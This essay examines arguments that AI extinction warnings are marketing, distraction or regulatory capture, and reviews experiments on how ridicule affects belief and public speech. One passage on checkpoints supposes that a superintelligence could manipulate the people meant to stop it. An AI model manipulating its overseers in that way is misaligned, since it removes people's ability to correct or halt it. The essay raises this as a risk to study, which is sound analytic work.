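Critics argue that warnings of extinction work as advertising because customers and investors hear them as claims about power, which is what AI companies sell. Techdirt made this charge against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in 2023 under the heading "AI Panic Marketing". It quoted the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers. Richard Seymour revived the charge after Coxon's resignation, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the weaker claim that such warnings *can* double as a pitch, which could be true even if everyone who made them was sincere.

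A warning about AI works as an advertisement only if its audience believes the technology is powerful and disregards the danger. Investors might well do that, since the profits would come soon and any catastrophe would affect everyone. Legislators and voters are less likely to, so the charge that such warnings are hype is more plausible when the speaker is courting investors than when testifying to a parliament.

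The Straits Times column *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (April 2026) describes two cases that show how hard it is to judge a company's warning by its motive. In 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model anyway, and according to the column the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI. In 2026 Anthropic said the same of its Mythos model and gave access to only a few vetted companies. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the danger. The column treats the warning as more hype, but calls Anthropic's evidence "unsettling" because Mythos had found previously unknown security flaws in several operating systems.

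A company would publish a warning if its product were dangerous, but also if it only wanted the product to seem dangerous, so outsiders should ask for claims they can test. They can test a list of software flaws, since the makers of the software can look for them, but not a statement that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

The science writer Philip Ball makes a subtler case in Prospect. He thinks the companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and he doesn't think they are lying, because they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". He was dismayed that the coverage of Coxon and his supporters paid so little attention to where their claims came from. Journalists assumed that people who build a technology must know best what it will do. He quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that the news treats both boosters and doomers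 as experts and ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box".

This is a fair complaint about journalists. Someone who trains language models has no special knowledge of how a pandemic spreads or how a government falls, and an interviewer should have asked Coxon about those steps. Ball goes further and says that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing" rather than the numbers or probabilities. That can't be right if the question is whether the danger exists. Boosters and doomers agree that AI may become extremely powerful, but their agreement doesn't make the claim false, and a sceptic has to argue against it directly. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender did so in a BBC interview, describing company warnings as part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", a criticism that an advocate can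 answer with evidence.

Some critics of the industry are dissatisfied with the theory that warnings about AI are advertising. Blix and Glimmer, left-wing writers hostile to the big technology companies, argue in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that it is "dangerously inadequate" to reduce AI to hype or doomerism to advertising. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes left-leaning critics who reflexively responded to Coxon by saying that the companies were just trying to scare people. The writer shares their suspicion and finds the insiders' percentages absurd, but thinks the reaction fits too easily with what such critics already believe.

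### What the replies show

Coxon had expected the charge. The Washington Times (2026) quotes his statement "This is not a marketing stunt" and his claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, the companies have been understating their fears, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. Outsiders cannot check private conversations, but several named colleagues supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent and said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which is an unlikely message for a company to choose as marketing.

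Coxon also says he gave up money. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he told Axios that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation. People seldom give up money to spread a claim they think is false, so this is good evidence that he was sincere. The evidence is incomplete, because his remark covered only Anthropic and he had spent longer at OpenAI. He could also be sincere and still be wrong about AI, and an investor could still hear his warning as a recommendation.

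Many advocates have never worked for an AI company, and critics suspect them of profiting from their warnings instead. Techdirt's column has a second heading, "AI Panic as a Business", for people who have made a career of warning about AI. It also reports that the Musk Foundation supplied 3.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's 4 million euro budget in 2021. Musk has since founded his own AI company. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* observes that whistleblowers can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Advocates can therefore gain from their warnings, but most people who argue about AI for a living have a similar interest, including LeCun, who worked for Meta when he praised Vinsel's post.

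A further reply is that companies have tried to keep their staff quiet. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) cites a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator, in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. A firm that regarded every frightening story as free advertising would have no reason to do this. But a firm might want people to hear that its product is astonishingly powerful without hearing that its safety work is poor, and restrictive agreements would help it control which message spreads. The allegation therefore counts against the idea that companies want staff to sound the alarm, but it doesn't show that companies dislike alarms they can control.

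Big Technology disputes the marketing explanation by pointing to the consequences of the September warnings. Politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses, just when the companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations and sell shares. "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure," the newsletter concludes. Alex Kantrowitz, who runs it, had earlier told Big Think that the large technology companies were the ones turning the doomer narrative into a weapon, so he has at least considered both sides. The warnings could still have been marketing that failed. The argument is stronger for future warnings, because a company that has seen its warnings lead to demands for a pause has less reason to issue them for effect.

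### The own-goal charge

Gary Marcus, the AI scientist who quoted the gibe about Harry Potter fan fiction, thinks that most advocates mean well but have sped up the technology they wanted to slow down. He argues in an essay on how doomers "own-goaled humanity" that they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" by proclaiming that language models would soon change the world. The companies became far richer and more powerful than their products deserved, and governments came to want the technology too. In his account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and for drones that act without human supervision. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then got Altman to sign a contract that Marcus considers weak and full of loopholes. Marcus suggests that hype may partly explain why Hegseth was so aggressive.

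This criticism is about consequences. Marcus says that he is "fully with the doomers in wanting to prepare for the future", and in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) he defended Coxon against people spreading falsehoods about his career. He thought Coxon's timing was badly wrong and the constant talk of doom was harmful, but he did not doubt that Coxon was reporting what people at the laboratories believe. To answer Marcus, an advocate has to argue that the warnings slowed AI more than they sped it up, or that keeping quiet would have been worse, because her sincerity does not address his criticism.

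The claim about money is true only if investors would have put in less without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence of this. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they offer a simpler explanation, which is that the success of ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, both attracted investors and alarmed the people who worry about extinction. If so, funding and warnings would have risen together even if neither had affected the other. This puts the burden of proof on Marcus, who gives no example of an investor whom a warning persuaded. Warnings may still have had some effect, since we can't observe what investors would have done without them.

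His example about governments has a similar weakness. Surveillance and drones are ordinary military interests, so an official could want AI for both without ever having heard that it might end the world. A defence ministry is also very unlikely to have overlooked ChatGPT.

The strongest evidence that AI-risk advocates helped the developers they feared is their documented funding of them, rather than the publicity they generated. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, granted OpenAI 30 million dollars. Jaan Tallinn, one of the movement's main donors, was an early investor in DeepMind. Both gave money to organisations that were trying to build advanced AI, partly in the hope of making them more careful. It is uncertain whether this was a mistake, because that depends on what less careful developers would have done otherwise.

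Marcus and Jones both add that false alarms will make people less willing to listen to a real one. Advocates therefore have a reason not to overstate their confidence or their predicted dates. But the argument only makes sense if a real alarm may come, so it is an odd one to make for anyone who thinks the subject is a fantasy.

### Distraction

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explains how talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which most critics who make this charge do not. It argues that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. If extinction becomes one of them, other subjects will get less attention.

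They add that a rule written for one danger may hinder work on another. Limits on the open release of AI models could make sense to someone who fears a runaway system, but they might also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. They support some research on unlikely catastrophes and object only to making extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. One of them, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, is a vice president at Google, which fits poorly with the theory that AI companies want everyone to talk about extinction.

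Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, set the popular version out as a formal argument. It needs two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has certain effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
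2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms of today's AI.

A critic therefore has to show that each effect exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it took something away from work on present harms. A rise in investment, for instance, could pay for work on bias as well as on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that critics have mostly not shown this, while accepting that there could be some trade-offs. For example, money spent on cleaning training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

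The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in all, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

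Participants in each study saw either no headlines or five headlines with short opening texts, all of one kind: AI as an existential threat, AI's immediate harms, or AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were in the next ten years, or how significant their impact would be. If warnings about extinction distract from immediate harms, people who have just read such warnings should care less about those harms.

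| What participants rated | Scale | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
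| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P-value is roughly the probability of getting an effect at least this large by chance if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not reliably make people less worried about immediate harms, and in the first study they made people slightly more worried. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of what they had read.

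One result supports the distraction argument. In the second study, people who read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just misses statistical significance at the 0.05 level after correction. Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study partly to check whether such results would replicate, and this one did not. The third study's figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42, though a very small fall remains possible.

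The experiments test how five headlines affect people's ratings. A participant can give both kinds of danger a nine, but legislators have limited committee time and editors have limited front-page space, and Richards and colleagues' argument is about choices under such limits. A single sitting also cannot reproduce years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in the minds of individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Hoes was also careful when the University of Zurich announced the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

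Evidence about institutions is thinner and comes from observation rather than experiment. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted the AI risks mentioned in English-language news from 27 countries into six types. Existential risks ranked fifth, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-safety risks and ahead of environmental ones. Existential risk evidently did not dominate coverage at that point, but the ranking cannot show what editors would have printed without it, and it predates the coverage of Coxon. The subject may not hold the public's attention for long either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

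Warnings about extinction had more success with political leaders. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of doomsday, notes that the question had reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament by late 2023. Britain's AI Safety Summit that year emphasised it. Yet President Biden's executive order on AI, from the same autumn, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk that critics had linked to "AI doomers". Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, cite critics who say that such bills steer American debate towards speculative threats. They may be right about the debate, but the laws that passed in California in 2024 addressed present harms. Newsom signed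 a bill on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models the following year.

Critics who call AI risk a "distraction" also assume that it deserves less attention than it gets. Whether it does depends on how likely the catastrophe is and whether preparing for it can wait. Richards and colleagues think preparation can wait, because a superintelligence would have to pass several checkpoints before it could kill us. People would have to build it, automate the economy that keeps it running, and perhaps give it control of weapons, and they could stop at any of these points. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, this argument depends on the premise that reaching a checkpoint gives people a real opportunity to intervene. They find that doubtful once a superintelligence exists, since it might manipulate the people meant to stop it. Earlier checkpoints are more dependable, but the call for a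 six-month pause was an attempt to use one.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine an argument from human frailty, according to which AI can destroy us only through human carelessness, malice or bad regulation. Since we have good reasons to reduce those anyway, the argument goes, we need to spend little on scenarios in which machines take over. This last step is weak. We may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness could be fatal. And if human frailty covers every possible cause of disaster, including a failure to foresee what a machine would do, then the advice to reduce it is too broad to guide anyone's work.

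### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Jones voices the suspicion that AI companies spread fear to get laws that "raise costs" for everyone and so hinder their rivals, and cites Anthropic's push for states to regulate AI faster. Such laws can indeed burden smaller companies more. If complying with a safety law costs 10 million dollars a year, a company with revenue of 10 billion spends 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of 20 million spends half.

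Fear would favour the leading companies in this way only if it made new laws more likely to pass, those laws weighed more heavily on small firms than on large ones, and the large firms preferred them to having none. The last condition is the easiest to check, because companies' lobbying gives evidence of which laws they prefer.

The AI companies' record is mixed. As the theory predicts, Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI models. But the next year, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill about catastrophic risk. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Musk supported it. According to Bareis and colleagues, the Center for AI Safety, a group worried about catastrophe, helped draft the bill, which proposed mandatory safety tests and legal liability for large companies.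 It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so most start-ups would have been exempt. Newsom vetoed it, citing the burden on the state's AI companies.

Rules against the open release of models would be better suited to regulatory capture. They would do great harm to small developers who build on free models and none to a company that sells access to a secret model. By the same reasoning, Meta had a commercial reason to want the fear to subside, since it was releasing its models openly when LeCun was mocking the doomers.

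Another version of the charge is that AI companies use fear to avoid regulation. The BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them* reports critics who think that fear encourages regulators to stand aside. Wonkette likewise accuses the companies of offering to regulate themselves so that nobody else will. If that is the plan, the companies should be lobbying against binding laws, whereas under the capture theory they should be lobbying for them. Different firms may be doing different things, and one firm may ask for a federal law while fighting a state one. But if a critic counts support for regulation and opposition to it as equal proof of self-interest, no lobbying record could refute the accusation.

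Swoboda and colleagues point out that industries under threat of regulation, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the risks of their products. AI companies differ because the quality that makes their product frightening also makes it worth buying. They may therefore have more to gain from candour than cigarette makers did, and still resist a law that would make them liable for harm. Even a law they want for selfish reasons may be a good one. Passengers are right to want safety inspections, for example, even though a large airline can afford them more easily than a new competitor can.

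## What ridicule does to an audience

People who call AI-risk advocates a cult or a sales force are mostly talking to undecided listeners, and are rarely trying to convert the advocates. Their jokes could make those listeners trust an advocate less, or avoid a claim because of who holds it. Laughter could also show listeners which opinion is safe to voice in company, and give them an excuse to skip the argument.

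Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether mocking AI-risk advocates, or calling them "doomers", changes what listeners believe. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments come closest, but they showed people warnings about extinction without mocking those who give them. The experiments below concern comedians, feminists, environmentalists and conspiracy theories, so they apply here only if audiences react to mockery of AI-risk advocates in the same way.

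### Trusting the speaker less

Few people can check an argument about machine learning themselves, so most have to rely on someone else's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a certain scientist is four times as likely to warn of the danger if it is real as if it is not. His warning should raise her estimate to about 17 per cent. If a joke convinces her that his warning is only twice as likely if the danger is real, her estimate should rise only to about 10 per cent. If the joke convinces her that he would say the same in either case, her estimate should stay at 5 per cent.

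As with the cult charge, distrust of the speaker gives her no reason to go below 5 per cent. She might go lower if she took the laughter as a sign that informed people had examined the claim and rejected it, but that would be reasonable only if the people laughing had examined it.

Jokes do not always lower people's opinion of their targets. *Is It You or Is It Me?*, by the psychologists Janes and Olson, describes a series of experiments from 1999 in which Olson and two colleagues exposed people to disparaging jokes about men or lawyers. The jokes changed neither the participants' attitudes to these groups nor the traits they attributed to them. Olson and his colleagues noted that men and lawyers have high status, and warned that jokes might do more damage to people on the margins of society. AI-risk advocates include people of both high and low status, so a joke may do little harm to the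 reputation of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, but a lot to that of an unknown blogger.

Telling a joke may have more effect than hearing one. In an earlier experiment that Janes and Olson also describe, participants recited jokes about Newfoundlanders, whom other Canadians sometimes stereotype. Those who recited disparaging jokes then expressed more negative stereotypes than those who recited harmless ones. They may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just said, or inferred from their own words that they thought badly of Newfoundlanders. The two sets of experiments used different targets, so they can't prove that tellers are more susceptible than listeners. If tellers are more susceptible, columnists who mock "doomers" every week may be influencing their own views more than their readers' views.

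### Not wanting to be one of them

A listener can also accept a claim but refuse to act on it because she dislikes the people she would be associated with. Nadia Bashir, then a doctoral student in psychology, and her colleagues tested this by studying attitudes toward feminists and environmentalists. They first asked people in Canada and the United States to describe typical activists, and the answers included "militant" and "eccentric."

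The University of Toronto's *Haters* (2013) describes the main experiments. In one, 62 undergraduates read a profile of a student and rated how much they would like to associate with her. The profile described a stereotypical feminist, a feminist who did not fit the stereotype, or a student whose commitment to feminism was not mentioned. In another, 89 undergraduates read a similar profile of a journalist, followed by an article on women's rights attributed to her. They then rated 22 statements about their own plans, such as getting involved in women's-rights initiatives at their school. Students who thought a "typical" feminist had written the article were less inclined to act on women's rights. An experiment with an environmentalist and 140 Americans recruited online had the same result.

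Jarrett (2014) reports in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists* that Bashir's team also used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The analysis suggested that the typical feminist was less persuasive because readers saw her as having the stereotypical traits. It suggested that the environmentalist was less persuasive for the same reason, and also because readers were reluctant to be associated with him.

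These samples were small. If the 89 students were divided equally among three profiles, each group had about 30 members. A comparison of two groups that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment on persuasion. When small experiments find an effect, their estimates of its size tend to be too large.

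Bashir's participants also read profiles rather than jokes. The experiments therefore show how people react once they have the stereotype in mind, but not whether mockery put it there. In Jarrett's account, the typical feminist took part in rallies while the atypical one held social events to raise money, so some participants may have disliked the typical feminist's methods rather than her image. An AI-risk advocate who proposes airstrikes on data centres can likewise put people off without being ridiculed.

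A movement's public image can also help it. Burrows, Selvanathan and Lickel argue that stereotypes of activists vary and that organisers can use the positive ones. The caricature of AI-risk advocates is partly flattering, since people who mock them for overrating their own intelligence usually concede that they are intelligent. That could make a listener more willing to believe them, even if she would not want to socialise with them.

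### Learning which view is safe

Janes and Olson studied how watching someone being mocked affects people, and called the effect "jeer pressure". In the first of two experiments published in 2000, participants watched an eight-minute video of a stand-up comedian. One group saw him ridicule another man, for example by claiming that a lonely hearts club had turned the man away because its members were "not that desperate". Another group saw him tell the same jokes about himself, and a third saw him tell jokes without a target.

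Participants then rated how funny some cartoons were, on a sheet that already showed ratings from "previous participants". Janes and Olson had invented these ratings, giving the funniest cartoons the lowest scores. People who had watched the comedian ridicule someone else copied the false ratings more closely than the other two groups did.

They also played a ring-toss game more cautiously. People who are not afraid of failing tend to stand at a moderate distance from the peg, where the throw is a fair challenge. Those who had watched the ridicule were more likely to stand very close, where they could hardly miss, or so far away that nobody could blame them for missing.

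In the second experiment, participants watched a lesson on changing a bicycle tyre in which the instructor kept making mistakes. One group heard him mock himself for them, and the other heard his assistant mock him with the same comments. As in the first experiment, people who heard someone else being mocked by another person conformed more and feared failure more. They also recognised words such as "humiliated" on a screen more quickly, which suggests they were thinking about rejection. Thoughts of rejection statistically accounted for the fear of failure but not for the conformity, which Janes and Olson think may have come from a simpler wish not to stand out.

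A little ridicule of a stranger was enough to push participants towards the apparent majority view, even though that view was wrong. The people in the videos could not have ridiculed the participants, and they did not mock anyone's opinion about cartoons. If a roomful of journalists laughing at a question about AI has the same effect on an audience, it will do so whether or not the question was foolish.

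This evidence has limits. *Is It You or Is It Me?* reports the direction of the effects but not their size. People also have little at stake when they rate a cartoon, and someone who had thought about AI for years would presumably be harder to sway. The ridicule also did not inhibit everything, since neither experiment found any effect on how many unusual uses for a brick participants could think of.

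*Shame Broadcasts Social Norms* (Schaumberg and Skowronek, 2024) cites earlier findings that people infer social norms from others' emotional reactions, such as a group's anger at someone's behaviour. An audience could infer norms from laughter in the same way, though laughter may affect some listeners more than others. Janes and Olson describe a 2001 experiment in which sexist jokes made men who scored high on hostile sexism think that others would tolerate sexism. The jokes did not have this effect on men with low scores, and sexist statements without humour did not have it on anyone. By analogy, jokes about doomers might embolden people who already thought AI risk was nonsense and have little effect on everyone else.

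Ridicule can also enforce a good norm. In a 1981 experiment, students received a course handout with cartoons ridiculing people who had not done the reading, a handout that insulted such people without humour, or a gentle reminder. The students who saw the cartoons did best on a surprise quiz. Janes and Olson suggest that ridicule works better than insult because a target who objects looks like a bad sport, and because the mocker seems witty rather than rude. An advocate who answers a joke about killer robots with a ten-minute explanation of AI systems' goals also looks like a bad sport, even if the explanation is correct.

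### Skipping the argument

A joke can entertain people without persuading them, because they may dismiss it as "only a joke." Nabi and colleagues (2007) call this message discounting. In their first study, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found their monologue funnier followed it more closely and argued with it less in their heads, but they also discounted it more.

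In the second study, 204 undergraduates read a message based on a routine by Chris Rock about medical research. Nabi and colleagues varied how funny it was and whether they attributed it to Rock. The students thought about the funny versions as deeply as the serious ones but discounted them more, and the funny versions were no more persuasive at first. A week later, the influence of the funny version attributed to Rock had grown, which is called a *sleeper effect*. The usual explanation is that people forget why they discounted a message sooner than they forget the message.

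If jokes about AI risk work in the same way, someone who hears Andrew Ng compare the risk to overpopulation on Mars may laugh, decide that a joke proves nothing, and keep her opinion. Weeks later, she may remember that the danger is supposed to be remote but forget that the idea came from a joke. An experiment that measured her opinion right after she heard it would miss most of the joke's effect.

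But Nabi and colleagues tested jokes that made a political argument, which many jokes about doomers don't. The students paid attention to the jokes but argued back less, which counts against the idea that laughter simply switches off thought. A listener who doesn't argue with a joke has no occasion to notice that it misdescribes its target or leaves the main reason for a warning unanswered.

### Ridicule against a false belief

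Defenders of ridicule can point to an experiment in which it seemed to do some good. For *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (2016), Orosz, Krekó and colleagues recruited 813 Hungarians and analysed the answers of the 709 who listened to every recording in full. All of them first heard a four-and-a-half-minute speech claiming that Jews secretly control the world, bankers exploit Hungary and the European Union oppresses it. They rated their agreement with eight statements on these themes, heard a second recording of about three minutes, and rated the statements again.

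| Second recording | Listeners | Fall in belief (d) | Belief below control group afterwards (d) | P for that gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational arguments | 172 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.011 |
| Ridicule of believers | 178 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.059 |
| Empathy with the accused groups | 186 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.333 |
| Weather forecast (control) | 173 | none | – | – |

Here d is a difference measured in standard deviations. Belief fell reliably after the ridicule and after the rational arguments, by nearly the same amount. The gaps from the control group look about twice as big as these falls, probably because the groups differed slightly by chance before they heard the second recording. The fall in belief is therefore the better measure, and for ridicule it was about three points on a scale with a range of 80.

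Small effects are normal in this field. *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a systematic review, found that tasks meant to make people think analytically also had only small effects. Orosz and colleagues suggest a more dramatic precedent from the 1940s, when the writer Stetson Kennedy exposed the Ku Klux Klan's secret rituals to public ridicule and recruitment supposedly fell to zero within two weeks. That story depends heavily on Kennedy's own account, which later writers have found to be partly embellished.

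Orosz and colleagues think ridicule worked by making listeners want to distance themselves from the people who hold the belief. The speaker linked conspiracy theorists with people who think that lizards run the world, and few listeners wanted to be associated with them. If this explanation is right, ridicule would work just as well against a true belief, since anyone can make the people who hold it look ridiculous. So the experiment is poor support for the idea that ridicule filters out bad claims and leaves good ones alone, because to do that it would have to respond to some difference between them.

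However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from contempt and how much from logic, because no group heard contempt alone. The mocking speech derided the same logical flaws that the rational speech refuted in detail, so some listeners may have changed their minds because they noticed a contradiction in the claim. The false cartoon ratings in Janes and Olson's experiment are better evidence that ridicule can push people away from the truth, although nobody there mocked the true opinion.

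Orosz and colleagues measured belief only once after the second recording, within minutes, so the effect they found may not last. It is also an average across listeners. *‘I think youtube’s turning me into a flat earther’*, a study of people who had left conspiracy communities, suggests that mockery is ineffective and may make believers defensive, while rational arguments without personal attacks seem less threatening to them. Former believers may misremember what changed their minds, but both results could be true if ridicule deters people who were only half interested and hardens those who had already joined. Ridicule of AI-risk advocates would then leave their movement with fewer casual sympathisers and more stubborn committed members.

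### Why so many people are still worried

After years of jokes about Skynet, many people worry about AI. In early April 2023, days after the laughter at the White House, YouGov found that 46 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who felt more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024 and 50 in 2025. Pew's question is broader than YouGov's, so these respondents may have been concerned about jobs or privacy rather than extinction.

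The polls don't establish that ridicule fails, because they can't show how worried people would have been without it. Over the same period, people also encountered ChatGPT, read about deepfakes and heard well-known scientists give warnings. Many may never have heard the word "doomer". An effect as small as the one in the Hungarian experiment would also be hard to detect in a poll. If ridicule lowered everyone's concern by 0.11 standard deviations, the share of Americans worried about extinction would fall from 46 per cent to about 42. That drop could decide a close vote, but it would go unnoticed among all the other influences on opinion.

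The polls rule out the strongest claims about ridicule's effect, since they show that it did not make fear of AI so embarrassing that only eccentrics would admit to it in a survey. Some people may mock simply because they enjoy it. *Are We Right about How Effective Mockery Is?*, a forum post, suggests that we may overrate mockery's effect on others because effectiveness is a more respectable reason for mocking people than enjoyment.

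Ridicule might still matter more among politicians, journalists and researchers than among the public. They hear more of it, they work in front of colleagues whose opinion affects their careers, and a reputation for silliness would harm them more than it would harm a voter. But they also know more about the subject, which should make them harder to sway with a joke. AI Impacts' surveys are evidence against a strong effect on at least researchers' private views, because the median answer to their question about extinction doubled between 2023 and late 2024.

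Those answers were anonymous to the outside world, like answers to an opinion poll. Janes and Olson's participants conformed to what they thought other people had said, and they may not have believed the cartoon ratings they copied. Ridicule could therefore change what people are willing to say at a meeting while barely changing what they privately think. If so, polls are a poor way to measure its effects, and the laughter at the White House is a better indication of them than YouGov's figures. No experiment has compared elites with the public on this point.

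### An experiment that would settle more of it

A direct test would have to separate contempt from criticism, which the Hungarian experiment did not do. Every participant could read the same short warning by an invented scientist, Dr Hall, who argues that companies may lose control of advanced AI. Researchers would randomly assign each participant one of four replies to it.

| | No reason given | Reason given |
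|---|---|---|
| **Civil** | Other scientists disagree with Dr Hall. | Other scientists think people would notice a dangerous system and switch it off. |
| **Mocking** | Other scientists call Dr Hall a doomer who has seen too many films. | Other scientists call Dr Hall a doomer who has seen too many films and forgotten the off switch. |

If the mocking replies lower belief by the same amount whether or not they contain a reason, contempt itself lowers belief. If they lower belief only when they contain a reason, mockery's defenders are right that jokes persuade through the arguments they contain. A fifth group should read the warning with no reply, because even a polite mention of disagreement may lower belief. To test the label alone, researchers could give further groups one of two news reports that are identical except that one calls Dr Hall an "AI doomer" and the other an "AI safety researcher".

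Participants should rate the danger, rate Dr Hall's competence and write down her main reason, to show whether the joke led them to skip it. Half should answer anonymously and half after being told that other participants will see their names and answers, since people may conform only in public. Everyone should answer again a week later, in case a joke they dismissed has begun to influence them.

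Nobody knows whether Dr Hall is right, so a study using only warnings about AI could not show whether ridicule works equally well against true and false claims. To test that, the researchers would also need warnings from obscure past episodes, half of them accurate and half mistaken. If mockery lowered belief in both kinds equally, it would not help listeners tell them apart, at least when they had no other information.

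The experiment would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations, researchers would need about 1,300 people who read mockery and 1,300 who do not. To test whether adding a reason changes the effect of mockery by that much, they would need about 10,400 people in all, close to the total in Hoes and Gilardi's three studies. They would need far fewer if they asked for people's views before and after the warning, as Orosz and colleagues did, but participants might then guess the experiment's purpose or stick to their first answer to be consistent.

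Elites would be harder to study in such numbers. An experiment with 300 legislative staff, half of whom read mockery, could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. A null result would rule out a large effect on the people who write the laws, but not an effect as small as the one in Hungary.

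## How ridicule silences people, and how the silence ends

Suppose a machine-learning researcher privately thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. If she says so at a conference, some colleagues may laugh, and others may be slower to hire her or work with her. If she keeps quiet, she loses only the relief of speaking honestly and whatever small influence her words would have had. She may decide to stay silent even though nobody has given her a reason to change her mind.

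### The cost of speaking

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for stating in public a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. In a simplified version of his account, a person says what she thinks only if

value to her of speaking honestly > social cost she expects

Ridicule makes it harder for people to say what they believe. They may soften their words to avoid ridicule, without lying outright. A researcher who fears extinction may tell a journalist that AI raises important long-term questions, and readers will conclude that she isn't very worried.

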